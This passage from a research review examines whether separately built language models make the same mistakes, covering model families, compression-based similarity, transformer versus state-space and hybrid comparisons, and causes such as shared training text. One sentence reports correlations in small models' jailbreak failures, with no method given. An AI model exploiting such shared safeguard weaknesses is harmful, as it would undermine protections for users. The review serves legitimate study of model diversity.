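The gap of 0.14 is substantial, but the 0.53 matters more to someone looking for independent models, because it shows that most of the correlation remains when the families differ. A single pattern common to the models accounted for 58% of the variation in their errors. However, question difficulty could easily produce such a pattern, and these correlations don't correct for it.

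*Hidden Clones* also grouped the models by their errors alone and compared these groups with the model families. The groups matched the families better than chance but imperfectly, scoring 0.43 with nine groups and 0.54 with twelve, on a scale where 0 is the match expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

The 67-model study whose unanimous failures turned out to be grading faults found smaller gaps in a 15-model comparison. The average error correlation was 0.528 within families and 0.459 across them in one set of results, and 0.402 and 0.380 in another. These figures predate the audit, so the gaps of 0.07 and 0.02 are weak evidence until someone recalculates them.

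*Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) comes closer to separating the effect of model family from that of question difficulty. It fitted an item response model to the answers of 24 language models to account for ability and difficulty, then correlated the errors that remained unexplained. Of the 276 possible pairs, the two with the highest correlations were both pairs from the same family, Phi first and Llama second.

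This evidence is suggestive but fragile. The paper labels its wider analysis of model families as post hoc, meaning it was conceived after looking at the data. The result for the two pairs also depends on a strict scoring rule, which required a model to answer correctly in all four arrangements of the options. Looser rules supported no conclusion. One of the models, Llama-3.2-1B, also chose the letter A in 90% of its guesses, so some of the unusual structure in the errors came from a habit unrelated to knowledge.

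The family effect doesn't appear everywhere. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) gave up to 15 small models Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. Models from the same family were not distinguishably more correlated than models from different families.

The models shared errors. Across four sets of problems, the correlation between different models' average errors on each problem ranged from 0.41 to 0.83. Part of this correlation came from a tendency linked to the size of the true answer. With that tendency removed, the correlations were still between 0.40 and 0.69. An audit flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong, but dropping them changed the models' average errors by only about 5%.

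Two single answers from the same model had error correlations between 0.73 and 0.91, compared with 0.37 to 0.60 for single answers from two different models. So it mattered which model gave the answer, but family made no detectable difference. With only 15 models, there were few same-family pairs, so a modest family effect could easily have gone unnoticed. Family may also matter more when models choose among fixed options than when they estimate a number.

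### Predicting shared failure from ordinary writing

Architecture, developer and accuracy are indirect evidence of how similar two models are. Tieman and Markou tried to measure similarity from text the models wrote, then tested whether it predicted shared mistakes on unrelated questions.

Their method uses file compression. A compressor, like the program behind a zip file, makes a text smaller by exploiting its patterns. If two texts have many patterns in common, a compressor can reuse what it picked up from one when it reaches the other, so the two texts together take up much less space than they do separately. The compression distance between texts x and y is

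(C(xy) − smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / (larger of C(x) and C(y))

where C is the compressed size and xy is the two texts joined together. Suppose each text compresses to 1,000 bytes. If the joined text compresses to 2,000 bytes, the texts share nothing the compressor can use, and the distance is 1. If it compresses to 1,500 bytes, the distance is 0.5. Two identical texts would have a distance close to 0.

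Tieman and Markou collected 50 responses from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts, 190,000 in all. For each of the 703 pairs of models, they measured the distances between the two models' responses to the same prompt and averaged them.

The plain distance predicted shared failure poorly. With the models' capability held fixed, pairs that were further apart had slightly more shared failure, not less. This is partly because compression also picks up how often each character occurs, so two models might get a large distance just because one uses more punctuation or formatting symbols.

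To remove this, Tieman and Markou shuffled the bytes of every response, which keeps the character counts but destroys the order. They measured the distances again on the shuffled text, used these to predict the original distances, and subtracted the predictions from the originals. A positive difference means that a pair writes less alike than its character counts suggest.

The correction can separate pairs of models that looked nearly the same distance apart. Before it, the distance was 0.675 between IBM's Granite and Nous Research's Hermes, and 0.678 between OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and xAI's Grok. After it, the distances were −0.047 and +0.013, respectively. In the sample responses, Granite and Hermes gave closely matching one-line titles, while GPT-5.6 and Grok gave answers that were similar in meaning but differed considerably in how much they elaborated.

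The corrected distance did predict shared failure. Tieman and Markou measured shared failure with their chance-corrected score for matching wrong answers (described earlier), using ten benchmarks that they had not used to measure the distances. They then correlated the model pairs' ranking by distance with their ranking by shared failure, controlling for each pair's average capability, its gap in capability and how similar the models' responses were in meaning.

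This partial rank correlation averaged −0.216 across the ten benchmarks, with a 95% interval from −0.309 to −0.122. Zero would mean no relationship, and −1 would mean that the pairs furthest apart always shared the fewest failures. The correlation was negative on every benchmark, and on four of them it was clearly different from zero when each was considered alone. It was strongest on Humanity's Last Exam, at −0.452.

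These benchmark-level intervals account for the same model appearing in more than one pair, unlike the published errors in the leaderboard regression. To calculate them, Tieman and Markou repeatedly drew sets of 38 models from their sample, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the correlation across all the pairs in each set.

A correlation of −0.216 corresponds to less than 5% of the variation in the rankings, so the distance would often mislead someone comparing just two pairs. It is more useful for comparing the extremes, where the pairs that wrote most alike had an average failure score of 0.167, about twice the 0.086 of those that wrote least alike. Sorting the pairs by the meaning of their responses instead gave nearly equal scores at the two ends, 0.141 and 0.139.

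The headline figure also depends on controlling for distance in meaning. That distance is strongly correlated with the corrected distance, at 0.789, and controlling for one of two closely related measures can make the other's effect look larger or smaller. Without the control, the average correlation is −0.148, with an interval from −0.245 to −0.050, which is the safer estimate of how much the corrected distance predicts in ordinary use.

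The main analysis does not control for shared developer or ancestry, so the distance may predict agreement partly because it detects related models. Models trained on the same data, or on each other's output, could easily pick up the same writing habits and misconceptions. The cause of the agreement would then remain uncertain, but the measure would be just as useful, since anyone who can send prompts to two commercial models can calculate it, even when the developers publish nothing about the models' design or training data.

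## Do models that are not ordinary transformers make different mistakes?

Transformers and state-space models trained on the same text miss the same facts somewhat more often than chance predicts. A false statement in the prompt can still affect them very differently. For hybrids, diffusion models and mixture-of-experts models, the available comparisons mostly give average scores, which cannot show whether the models make the same errors.

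In the leaderboard regression by Kim and colleagues, the coefficient for a shared architecture label was 0.076, but nearly all the models were transformers, so this result can't settle the question.

A clean test would train different kinds of network on the same text, at similar sizes and to similar accuracy, and compare their answers question by question. It would also need a control, such as two transformers trained on that text from different random starting points. If a transformer and a state-space model shared 60% of their mistakes, we would learn little about the effect of architecture until we knew whether two such transformers shared 60% or 90%.

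### Falcon Mamba and three transformers

Goel and colleagues compared Falcon3 Mamba, a state-space model with 7 billion parameters, with three transformers of similar size: Falcon3 7B from the same developer, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B v0.3. They compared the base versions, which have had only pretraining, and then the versions trained to follow instructions. They don't name the benchmark they used for this comparison, but they used MMLU-Pro and another multiple-choice benchmark, Big-Bench Hard, for their wider study of accuracy.

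The CAPA between the two Falcon models was 0.0619 for the base versions and 0.1111 for the instruction-trained ones. The table gives each Falcon model's CAPA with the two outside transformers:

| Versions | Outside transformer | CAPA with Falcon3 Mamba | CAPA with Falcon3 transformer |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Base | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0167 | 0.0422 |
| Base | Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.0105 | 0.0235 |
| Instruction-trained | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0665 | 0.1730 |
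| Instruction-trained | Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.0582 | 0.1584 |

Among the base models, the two Falcons are the most alike, although they have different architectures. Goel and colleagues suggest that training data and fine-tuning may matter more than architecture, and conclude that designs like Mamba "may not be enough to increase diversity".

The same numbers support the opposite conclusion about equally well. In every row, Mamba is less similar to the outside model than the Falcon transformer is, with a CAPA only 37% to 45% as high. If the kind of network made no difference, and the two Falcon models were otherwise alike, the two columns should be about equal.

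But the two Falcon models may also differ in other ways. Goel and colleagues chose Llama and Mistral models with accuracies within 5% of Mamba's, but they did not match the Falcon transformer's accuracy or any of the models' training data.

Low confidence can also make CAPA low, even when two models give identical answers. Two copies of a model that gets 40% of ten-option questions right would have a CAPA of only 0.04 if they always gave their top option a probability of 0.3 and split the rest evenly. Unless we know each model's CAPA with itself, we can't tell whether a score like 0.0167 reflects different answers or low confidence.

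### Matched pairs trained on the same text

*From Architecture to Output* (Sadi, Tasin and Naeem, 2026) came much closer to a controlled test. It used five pairs of existing models, each made up of a Pythia transformer and a Mamba state-space model. Both families were trained on the same collection of text, the Pile, and split text into tokens (words and pieces of words) in the same way. The models are small (130 million to 2.8 billion parameters), and none had instruction training.

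To test stored knowledge, Sadi and colleagues gave the largest pair 200 questions from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short, mostly obscure factual questions. Each model got 3 right, and both made factual errors on the same 182 questions. Sadi and colleagues conclude that replacing attention did not change the failure of recall.

Pythia and Mamba both made factual errors on 182 of the 200 questions, the smallest overlap possible given that Pythia made them on 187 and Mamba on 195. Only Pythia made a factual error on 5 questions, and only Mamba on 13. Each model got three questions right, with none in common. Both models were too weak for this test to show whether their errors coincide.

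A second set of 111 facts is more useful because the models knew many of them. It covers national capitals, chemical symbols and who wrote well-known books. Sadi and colleagues first asked the models about each fact without giving them any text. The overlap can be calculated from their counts of the facts that each model in a pair knew and the facts that both knew. The table leaves out the smallest pair of models, which often failed to read the texts in a later test.

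| Pair (Pythia / Mamba) | Both wrong | Expected if independent | Only Pythia wrong | Only Mamba wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 410M / 370M | 45 | 35.9 | 25 | 12 |
| 1B / 790M | 13 | 10.6 | 71 | 1 |
| 1.4B / 1.4B | 4 | 1.5 | 24 | 2 |
| 2.8B / 2.8B | 6 | 1.2 | 10 | 2 |

In every pair, the two models were both wrong more often than they would be if their errors were independent. For the largest pair, the error correlation was about 0.48. Differences in difficulty probably explain part of this, because the list mixes well-known facts with less familiar ones, such as the capital of Burkina Faso.

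The overlap is also far from complete. Between them, the two largest models missed 18 facts, but both missed only 6 of those. In the 1B / 790M pair, Mamba knew 97 facts and Pythia only 27, although both were trained on the same text. Without a second Pythia of each size for comparison, these counts can't show how much of the difference comes from architecture.

### When the prompt contains a falsehood

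The kind of network made a much clearer difference when Sadi and colleagues planted a false statement in the prompt. They might write that the capital of Australia is Sydney, for example, and then ask what the capital is. They placed the false statement first, in the middle or last among 8 or 30 unrelated true statements, which gave six tests for each fact and 666 in all.

| Pair (Pythia / Mamba) | Pythia repeated the falsehood | Mamba repeated it | Only Pythia did | Only Mamba did |
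|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 410M / 370M | 646 | 427 | 228 | 9 |
| 1B / 790M | 653 | 542 | 113 | 2 |
| 1.4B / 1.4B | 648 | 186 | 462 | 0 |
| 2.8B / 2.8B | 650 | 566 | 90 | 6 |

Being able to answer correctly beforehand did little to stop the transformers from repeating a planted falsehood. In the longer texts, there were 279 tests where the largest Pythia and the largest Mamba had both answered correctly beforehand. Pythia repeated the falsehood in 264 of them and Mamba in 210. A failure to read the text doesn't fully explain Mamba's lower rate, because when the planted statement was true and the largest Mamba hadn't answered correctly beforehand, it repeated the statement in 7 of 8 longer texts. However, Sadi and colleagues can't rule out that Mamba reads a statement less reliably when it conflicts with a stored fact.

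The benefit of checking Pythia's answers against Mamba's would depend heavily on the pair of models. The 2.8B Mamba repeated 86% of the falsehoods that its Pythia partner repeated, so comparing their answers would rarely reveal these errors, while the 1.4B Mamba repeated only 29% of its partner's.

Sadi and colleagues also tested four transformers from other families (three Qwen2.5 models and one SmolLM2), and each repeated at least 98.8% of the falsehoods in the longer texts. So on this task, transformers from separate developers gave the same wrong answers almost every time, while a state-space model trained on the same data as Pythia often did not. This is the best evidence here that a different kind of network can make different mistakes.

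This result still needs some caution because the prompts included two worked examples with instructions to answer only from the text, so a model that repeated the falsehood was also following instructions. Mamba's rate in the longer texts also ranged from 29% to 76%, with no steady trend by model size. Since there was only one model at each size, some of the gap could come from details of a particular training run.

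### Copying and retrieval with a fixed-size memory

A state-space model's fixed-size memory makes exact copying hard, because a long list of names and numbers can contain more information than the memory can hold.

Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues (2024) made the first large controlled comparison, in *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*. They trained a transformer and two state-space models, Mamba and Mamba-2, each with about 8 billion parameters, on the same 1.1 trillion tokens. In one test, the models read a phone book and then had to give one person's number. The transformer was almost always right with phone books of up to about 4,000 tokens, while the state-space models began to make mistakes at about 500 tokens.

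The Mamba models' wrong numbers usually had several correct digits in the right places, which Waleffe and colleagues call "fuzzy memory". These mistakes clearly differ from the transformer's, but Mamba still isn't a useful check on the transformer when the transformer is nearly always right, because in almost every disagreement Mamba is the one that is wrong.

The comparison also shows that a test's format can create differences in errors. On MMLU, the four-option test used in the HELM data, the transformer scored 46.3% and Mamba-2 scored 29.2%, not far above guessing. Waleffe and colleagues then removed the lettered options from the prompt and measured the probability each model assigned to the full text of each answer. With this format, the transformer scored 39.2%, Mamba-2 38.2% and Mamba 39.3%.

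The state-space models apparently knew about as much as the transformer but had trouble matching their knowledge to an answer letter. A question-by-question comparison in the usual format would therefore have found many errors that only Mamba-2 made and that had little to do with what it knew. After training on 3.5 trillion tokens, Mamba-2 was only 1.4 points behind the transformer in that format.

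Memory size doesn't fully explain failed retrieval. In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) gave two Mamba-2 models the person's name before the phone book. A model then has to keep only one number, which should fit easily, but accuracy still fell as the phone book grew.

The reason lies in how the memory changes with each token. In each layer, the update is

h_t = e^(Δ_t A) × h_(t−1) + Δ_t B_t × x_t

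where h_t is the memory after token t, x_t is the layer's current representation of that token, and A and B_t control what the memory loses and gains. The gate Δ_t sets the balance. A high value overwrites much of the old memory with the new token, and a low value keeps the old memory and mostly ignores the token. The layer calculates the gate from x_t alone, so the gate can favor the right phone number only if x_t already carries the information that this is the number to remember.

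Yarden and colleagues put a single marker word in front of the right entry. On long phone books, this more than doubled the accuracy of one of the models, an 8-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA. When they copied the gate values for the phone number's ten digits from a run with the marker into a run without it, accuracy rose almost to the level with the marker. Copying the values in the other direction lowered accuracy to the level without the marker.

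With the marker, a simple classifier could identify the entry that mattered from the model's representations after one or two layers. Without it, the classifier didn't reach its best performance until nearly ten layers in, and the gates took several more layers to reflect the same information. By then, the model had already passed some of the layers where it needed to store the number.

In *Achilles' Heel of Mamba*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that small Mamba models also struggled to match a sequence with its reverse, such as 1234 with 4321, while transformers did it easily. They traced this weakness to a different part of the design, a step that blends neighboring tokens before they reach the memory. Letting the tokens bypass that step greatly improved performance, so some of the mistakes that set Mamba apart may disappear as designs improve.

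### Hybrids

A hybrid model needs only a few attention layers to avoid the copying weakness. Waleffe and colleagues built one with 56 layers, only 4 of which use attention. A version adapted for long texts looked up numbers perfectly in phone books of more than 150,000 tokens. On this kind of task, a hybrid is therefore unlikely to make the mistakes that distinguish a pure state-space model from a transformer.

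*Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (Li and Merrill, 2026) is the closest comparison of a hybrid and a transformer. It compares Olmo Hybrid with Olmo 3, which both have 7 billion parameters and closely matched training data and methods. At each point in a text, Li and Merrill measured the probability each model gave to the actual next token.

The hybrid did better on most kinds of word. On average, it gave about 3.9% more probability to words that carry content, such as nouns and verbs, and 2.4% more to grammatical words such as "the" and "of". Its advantage almost vanished when the text repeated a long earlier passage, which a transformer can copy.

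Li and Merrill also built artificial tests. In one, a text described two people or objects and later included a question about which of them had a certain property. The hybrid stayed above chance at every distance between the description and the question, while the transformer fell below chance at some intermediate distances. The transformer was better at predicting the bracket or tag that closes an earlier one.

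These are real differences in what the two models do well, but they are averages over many predictions. If the hybrid gives the right word a probability of 0.26 and the transformer gives it 0.25, both may still rank the same wrong word first.

Benchmark averages also don't show whether two models fail on the same problems. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) reports scores of 74.3% for the hybrid and 75.2% for Olmo 3 on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic problems. If the two models' errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 6.4% of the problems. But the same scores are possible with any overlap from zero to 24.8% of the problems.

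### Diffusion and mixture-of-experts models

*Neither Parallel Nor Sequential* (2026) compares DiffusionGemma, a diffusion model, with a matched version of Gemma 4 that writes from left to right. The left-to-right model scores 70% on GSM8K, and DiffusionGemma scores between 66% and 73% in two runs. Their scores on factual questions are also close. The comparison uses only about 30 prompts per task, so it could miss a moderate difference in accuracy. Even with more prompts, similar scores would not show whether the two models failed on the same ones.

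*DLLM Agent* (2026) provides slightly more direct evidence because it splits the results by type of task. Its diffusion and left-to-right agents both solve 15.5% of the tasks overall. The left-to-right agent does better when each fact leads to the next, and the diffusion agent does better when it has to satisfy several conditions at once or reconcile conflicting evidence. If they had failed on exactly the same tasks, their scores would match within each type, so at least some of their failures differ. Two runs of the same agent would probably differ somewhat too, so this is weak evidence that the difference comes from the type of model.

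*Diffusion-Proof* (2026) measured how well a diffusion model and a left-to-right model predicted the text of 190 correct mathematical proofs. After both had been trained on proofs, their losses had a correlation of 0.98. This mainly shows that the same proofs were hard for both models to predict, not that the models make the same mistakes. The diffusion model also had to predict one token at a time for this measurement, which removed much of what makes it different. When the models wrote their own proofs, the diffusion model did better on every benchmark.

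Varied writing is not evidence of varied mistakes either, because two models could open a story differently and still give the same wrong date for a battle. *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) trained small models of both kinds on the same 50 million tokens. The left-to-right model began 99.8% of its texts with the same word, while 93.4% of the diffusion model's openings were unique.

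For mixture-of-experts models, *Olmo Hybrid* again reports only average scores. Kimi Linear, which uses 3 billion of its 48 billion parameters for each token, averages 68.5 on mathematics. Qwen 3 8B, which is dense, meaning it uses all its parameters for each token, averages 67.2. Kimi Linear is also a hybrid, and it was trained on 6 trillion tokens, compared with 36 trillion for Qwen 3, so even question-level results for this pair couldn't isolate the effect of the mixture-of-experts design.

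### Why similar representations do not establish similar errors

Researchers can also compare what happens inside different networks. *Towards Universality* (2024) found similar internal features, which are patterns of activity that respond to particular kinds of text, in Pythia, Mamba and RWKV. RWKV, like Mamba, has a running memory. Similar features do not necessarily mean that the models make similar mistakes.

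A controlled study of their predictions shows why that doesn't follow. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, trained six small models of each of these three designs on the same text in the same order, a control that the Pythia and Mamba pairs lacked. From step 80 of 4,000 onward, the probabilities that the models gave to ordinary words in sentences had correlations of at least 0.93 between models, both within and across designs.

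At step 80, though, the models had completed only 2% of their training and could have learned few facts. The correlation was already very high because they had all picked up simple patterns, such as which words are common and which tend to follow others. Michaelov and colleagues found that word frequency, short word sequences and similarity to the surrounding text explained up to 98% of the variation in the models' predictions. Models that share these patterns can still give different answers to factual questions, such as what the capital of Australia is.

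*Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) compared the internal representations of four transformers (Qwen2.5, Pythia, SmolLM2 and OLMo) with those of a Mamba model. All five models had between 1 and 2 billion parameters. The researchers ran short texts through each model and averaged its final-layer activity over all the tokens in each text. For each text, they found which other text the model represented most similarly.

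Two transformers had the same text as the closest match to a given text 39% of the time on average, while Mamba and a transformer did so 23% of the time. Chance agreement would be 0.6%. On a second set of texts, the figures were 47% and 31%. Mamba and Pythia were both trained on the Pile, but they agreed less often than any two transformers did. Gabriel and colleagues caution that averaging over tokens may understate Mamba's similarity to the transformers.

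They then rotated the five sets of representations into one shared space. Given one model's representation of a new text, they could pick out another model's representation of the same text from 32 candidates more than 90% of the time.

A question's position in this space predicted whether Pythia would answer it correctly only because it revealed the type of question. Pythia missed all 24 arithmetic questions and answered 21 of 24 factual ones correctly. Among factual questions alone, Gabriel and colleagues found no detectable link between position and correctness, but they could easily have missed a weak one because Pythia made only 3 errors in one factual set and 5 in the other.

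OLMo is the clearest example that models can have similar representations but very different accuracy. It got every question wrong in all four of the study's question-answering tests, because it produced nearly the same generic text whatever the question was. On one set of 48 questions, Qwen2.5 got 98% right and Mamba 75%. Yet OLMo's representations fit the shared space about as well as the other models' did, and the researchers could match texts between it and every other model at least 77% of the time.

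## Why would separately built models err alike?

Hard questions and tempting options explain part of the agreement between models from different companies, but they don't explain why the same wrong option is tempting to so many models. The models may have learned from the same text or misinterpret certain tasks in the same way, or their developers may have used the same post-training data or each other's models. Most of the evidence comes from comparing finished models, which is a much better way to measure how similar they are than to find out why they are similar.

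### Shared training text

Developers collect much of their pretraining text from the same web. If that text repeats a misconception, models that learn from it should give the same wrong answer, as five models apparently did with the outdated rule on plastics. If the text contains very little about a subject, the models should all do badly on it, but their wrong answers should vary more, because they didn't learn the same one from a common source.

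To look for shared misconceptions about writing systems, Fukui (2026), in *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o, Grok-3-mini and DeepSeek-V3 the same ten yes-or-no questions about each of 300 scripts, such as whether it is written from right to left or used for religion. The answer key was a database that Fukui had built earlier, partly with a language model's help. The models' accuracy ranged from 74.5% to 81.5%.

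For each of the ten features, Fukui calculated how often a model wrongly answered "yes", then subtracted the rate expected if the model had guessed "yes" as often as the feature occurs. These deviations had rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.95 between models. For wrong "no" answers, the correlations were 0.90 to 0.98. Fukui concludes that the bias lies in the text that all four models learned from.

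The correlations are much weaker evidence than they look. The expected rate depends only on the feature, so Fukui subtracts the same ten numbers from every model's results. Two models that made no mistakes would therefore have a correlation of 1. Fukui reports that the models' raw error rates agree less closely, as we would expect if the subtraction creates some of the agreement.

The answers themselves are better evidence. All four models gave the same wrong answer to 172 questions, when about five would be expected if their errors were independent. The religion question was especially hard, but its average accuracy of 51.6% doesn't explain the overlap. All four models were wrong on 75 of the 300 scripts, whereas independent models with the same average accuracy would all be wrong on at most about 16.

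In all 75 cases the models answered "yes" where the answer key has "no". Fukui attributes this to web text, which describes many less familiar scripts mainly through their sacred uses, so models assume that such a script is religious. That is plausible, but these are also the most doubtful answers in the key. It lists the Mongolian and Manchu scripts as not religious, and Fukui accepts that their wide use for copying Buddhist texts could justify a "yes".

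Some of the other 97 shared errors have the same problem. According to the key, Arabic and hiragana don't use diacritics. But Arabic can mark vowels with signs above and below the letters, and hiragana adds two small strokes to turn "ka" into "ga", so the models may well have been right. The number of real shared mistakes will be unknown until specialists recheck the key, as Fukui recommends.

Even with a perfect answer key, Fukui could not have identified the cause of the shared errors, because the study had no comparison model trained on different text and post-training could have given all four models the same habits.

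Models can also err in different places on a subject that is probably rare in their training text. *From Outliers to Errors* (2026) examined four models' translations from Pali, the language of many early Buddhist scriptures. Of the 150 passages where at least one model made a major error, 132 had a major error from only one model.

The count could miss some overlap, because the reviewers judged only translations that scored above a threshold on an automatic measure of drift, which left out 322 of the 600 translations of these passages. Among the translations they did judge, the shared gap did not lead to widespread shared failure. If we set aside one faulty translation per passage, only 19 of the other 128 had a major error.

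### A shared way of misreading the task

Models could also agree on a wrong answer because they all answer the same question, one slightly different from the question in the prompt.

Suppose that, across all the houses in a city, each extra bedroom goes with a price $50,000 higher, largely because houses with more bedrooms are larger. Among houses with the same floor area, an extra bedroom means smaller rooms and might lower the price by $5,000. A regression coefficient measures this second figure, the effect of a bedroom with floor area held fixed. A language model that instead gives the simple association between bedrooms and price will be $55,000 too high, and so will every other model that makes the same mistake.

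Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, asked Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and a preview version of Gemini 3 Flash to guess regression coefficients from the names and descriptions of the features, without seeing the data. Statisticians can use such guesses as a starting point when they have little data. Across four tests with 34 coefficients in total, the pairwise correlations between the models' errors were 0.957, 0.970 and 0.986.

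Subtracting the same true value from two models' guesses can inflate the correlation between their errors, as it did with forecasts. But on California housing prices, the guesses themselves from Claude and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had a correlation of 0.985, about the same as repeated guesses from a single model (0.983).

If the models confuse simple associations with coefficients, their errors should follow the gap between the two, which Zou and Liu could calculate for every feature from the full data. On California housing, that gap accounted for at least 94% of each model's squared error, compared with 12.5% for a pattern chosen at random. Zou and Liu then removed this part of the errors and calculated the correlations again:

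| Test | Claude and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Claude and Gemini 3 Flash | The two Gemini models |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| California housing | 0.99 → 0.78 | 0.96 → 0.23 | 0.96 → 0.09 |
| Diabetes | 0.93 → 0.65 | 0.91 → 0.61 | 0.98 → 0.90 |
| Breast cancer | 0.99 → 0.75 | 0.98 → 0.77 | 1.00 → 0.99 |
| Random coefficients | 0.89 → 0.96 | 0.92 → 0.98 | 1.00 → 0.99 |

The confusion seems to explain most of the agreement on California housing for two of the three pairs, but a correlation of 0.78 remains for the third. Each figure is based on only eight coefficients, so the differences between pairs are imprecise.

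Zou and Liu claim this explanation only for the California data. On the diabetes data, the gap seemed to account for 76% of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's squared error, but the figure fell to 3% when they estimated the gap on one part of the data and checked it on another.

In the last test, the true coefficients came from a random number generator, so no model could have known them, and the models guessed from the features' names. When Zou and Liu removed the names, Claude gave zero for every coefficient. The high correlations in this test therefore show that the models share expectations, but those expectations aren't misconceptions about anything real.

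A clearer prompt didn't help much. When Zou and Liu gave Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite the correlations between the features and told it to hold the other features fixed, the share of its error that followed the gap fell only from 98% to 96% on California housing. The model may have interpreted the request correctly but learned only the simple association. If ordinary writing mostly reports simple associations, then this apparent misreading comes from shared training text.

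On California housing, the newer Gemini 3 Flash made errors about 40% smaller than the other two models did, but its errors still had a correlation of 0.96 with theirs. A better model can make smaller versions of the same errors, and correlation does not measure that reduction in size.

### Shared post-training

Developers may use the same or similar instruction data in post-training. If this is a major cause of error agreement, separately built models should become more alike after post-training, and models with the same instruction data should err alike even when their pretraining differs.

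Goel and colleagues found some support for the first prediction. They compared base models only with other base models, and instruction-tuned models only with other instruction-tuned models. On both of their benchmarks, CAPA rose with accuracy in both groups, but more steeply among the instruction-tuned models. In their smaller comparison of Falcon, Llama and Mistral models, every pair was also more alike in its instruction-tuned versions than in its base versions.

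Goel and colleagues suggest that the instruction-tuned models may have learned from similar instruction datasets, but they did not test this. The models' overconfidence is a serious alternative explanation, because overconfidence alone can raise CAPA. Repeating the comparison with only each model's chosen answer would show how much of the steeper trend remains.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested the second prediction by training two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on their own instruction data and on each other's, with three random seeds for each combination. They then measured 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational judgment.

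The anchoring test, for example, compared a model's answers when it was simply asked how much to allocate with its answers when it was first asked whether it would allocate more than 74%. Each bias score runs from −1 to 1. T5 and OLMo started out with very different biases. After their original post-training, T5 scored 0.50 and OLMo −0.32 on one test of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion sounds true.

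The bias scores grouped more clearly by pretrained model than by instruction data. If instruction data had caused the biases, models with the same instruction data should have had similar scores. Itzhak and colleagues had adjusted the models with a method that approximates full training but uses less compute, which might have preserved more of the original model. But they found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fully trained on two shared instruction datasets.

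This is good evidence that instruction data isn't the main source of these biases, though such data could still add to them. The evidence is less direct for matching wrong answers, because a bias score averages over many scenarios and two models with the same score can fail on different ones. OLMo and T5 differ in network design and size as well as pretraining text, so the swap can't show which part of pretraining matters.

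*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely small models' safeguard failures correlated across items. The correlation was 0.984 for models from the same pretraining run, 0.811 for models that shared only the pretraining data, and 0.779 for models whose data differed too. If wrong answers to ordinary questions follow the same pattern, chance events in pretraining noticeably reduce agreement between models, but much of that agreement doesn't require exactly the same data.

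### Learning from other models' outputs

A developer can also have an existing model write training answers for a new one, a method called distillation. The new model may then learn the older one's mistakes. If distillation causes error agreement, the two models should share even errors that few other models make.

There is reason to suspect an undisclosed link between Google's Text-Unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3. When both models answered a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, compared with 97% for two Llama models with a known link. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between Text-Unicorn and Palmyra.

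Shared web text is a poor explanation for such a close match, since the average HELM pair matched on only 60%. Ordinary distillation doesn't fit well either, because a model that had learned from another's answers would still make some mistakes of its own, and these two almost never gave different wrong answers. They look more like one model, or two very close copies, listed under two names. A mix-up in the leaderboard's records could also explain the match.

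The pair shows that models released under different company names don't always give different sets of answers. It doesn't show that companies commonly train on each other's outputs, and it can't explain why typical pairs agree. It is one of 2,485 HELM pairs, and leaving it out would lower average agreement by less than 0.0002.

### An experiment that could separate the causes

Researchers have tested some of these causes by changing them. Itzhak and colleagues swapped the instruction data, and Chang and colleagues varied the data and the random seeds. Sadi and colleagues' matched Pythia and Mamba models were trained on the same text but differed in how often they repeated a planted falsehood, so shared text does not guarantee shared errors. But Fukui's case for shared text, Goel and colleagues' suggestion about instruction data, and any explanation for Text-Unicorn and Palmyra are inferences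 from finished models.

A better experiment would train many small models from scratch and change one ingredient at a time. The baseline would be pairs that differ only in their random seed. Researchers would then measure how far agreement when both wrong falls below that baseline, using questions with verified answers:

| What else differs between the two models | What a large fall would point to |
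|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Shared misconceptions in the text |
| Kind of network | Network design |
| Instruction data | Shared post-training |
| The model that wrote the training answers | Distillation |

Suppose the baseline pairs choose the same wrong answer on 75% of the four-option questions that both models miss. Chance agreement would be 33%, since each question has three wrong options. If agreement falls to 45% when the models have different pretraining text, but only to 70% when they have different instruction data, the pretraining text would be the more important cause.

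Researchers could test whether shared text causes shared mistakes by inventing facts, such as the founding date of an imaginary town, and adding documents that repeat a particular wrong date to only some of the training collections. If models trained on those documents give that date while the others give various dates, the text must have caused the shared mistake. Replacing one web collection with another would be too weak a test, because both could contain the same popular misconceptions. Invented facts could also test distillation, if researchers gave the wrong date only to the model that writes the training answers and kept the town out of those answers. If a model trained on those answers still gave the wrong date more often than other models did, it would have picked it up indirectly.

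Itzhak and colleagues considered pretraining one model on several bodies of text but rejected the idea as too costly. Some of the small models needed for such work already exist, however. The matched models from Michaelov and colleagues cover three kinds of network. DataDecide, the public collection that Chang and colleagues used, includes 1-billion-parameter models trained on 25 versions of the training data, with three seeds for each version.

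Model size would still be a problem, because small models have not learned many facts that the largest models have. Small models may share mistakes mostly because they lack these facts, while the largest models may share misconceptions that persist despite much more training.

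## What happens when models judge each other or vote?

A language model that grades another's answers tends to approve the mistakes it would have made itself, and a vote can't correct a mistake that most of the voters share. The size of these effects in practice is less certain, because the models in most studies also differ in accuracy, which affects every score.

### How a shared mistake gets past a judge

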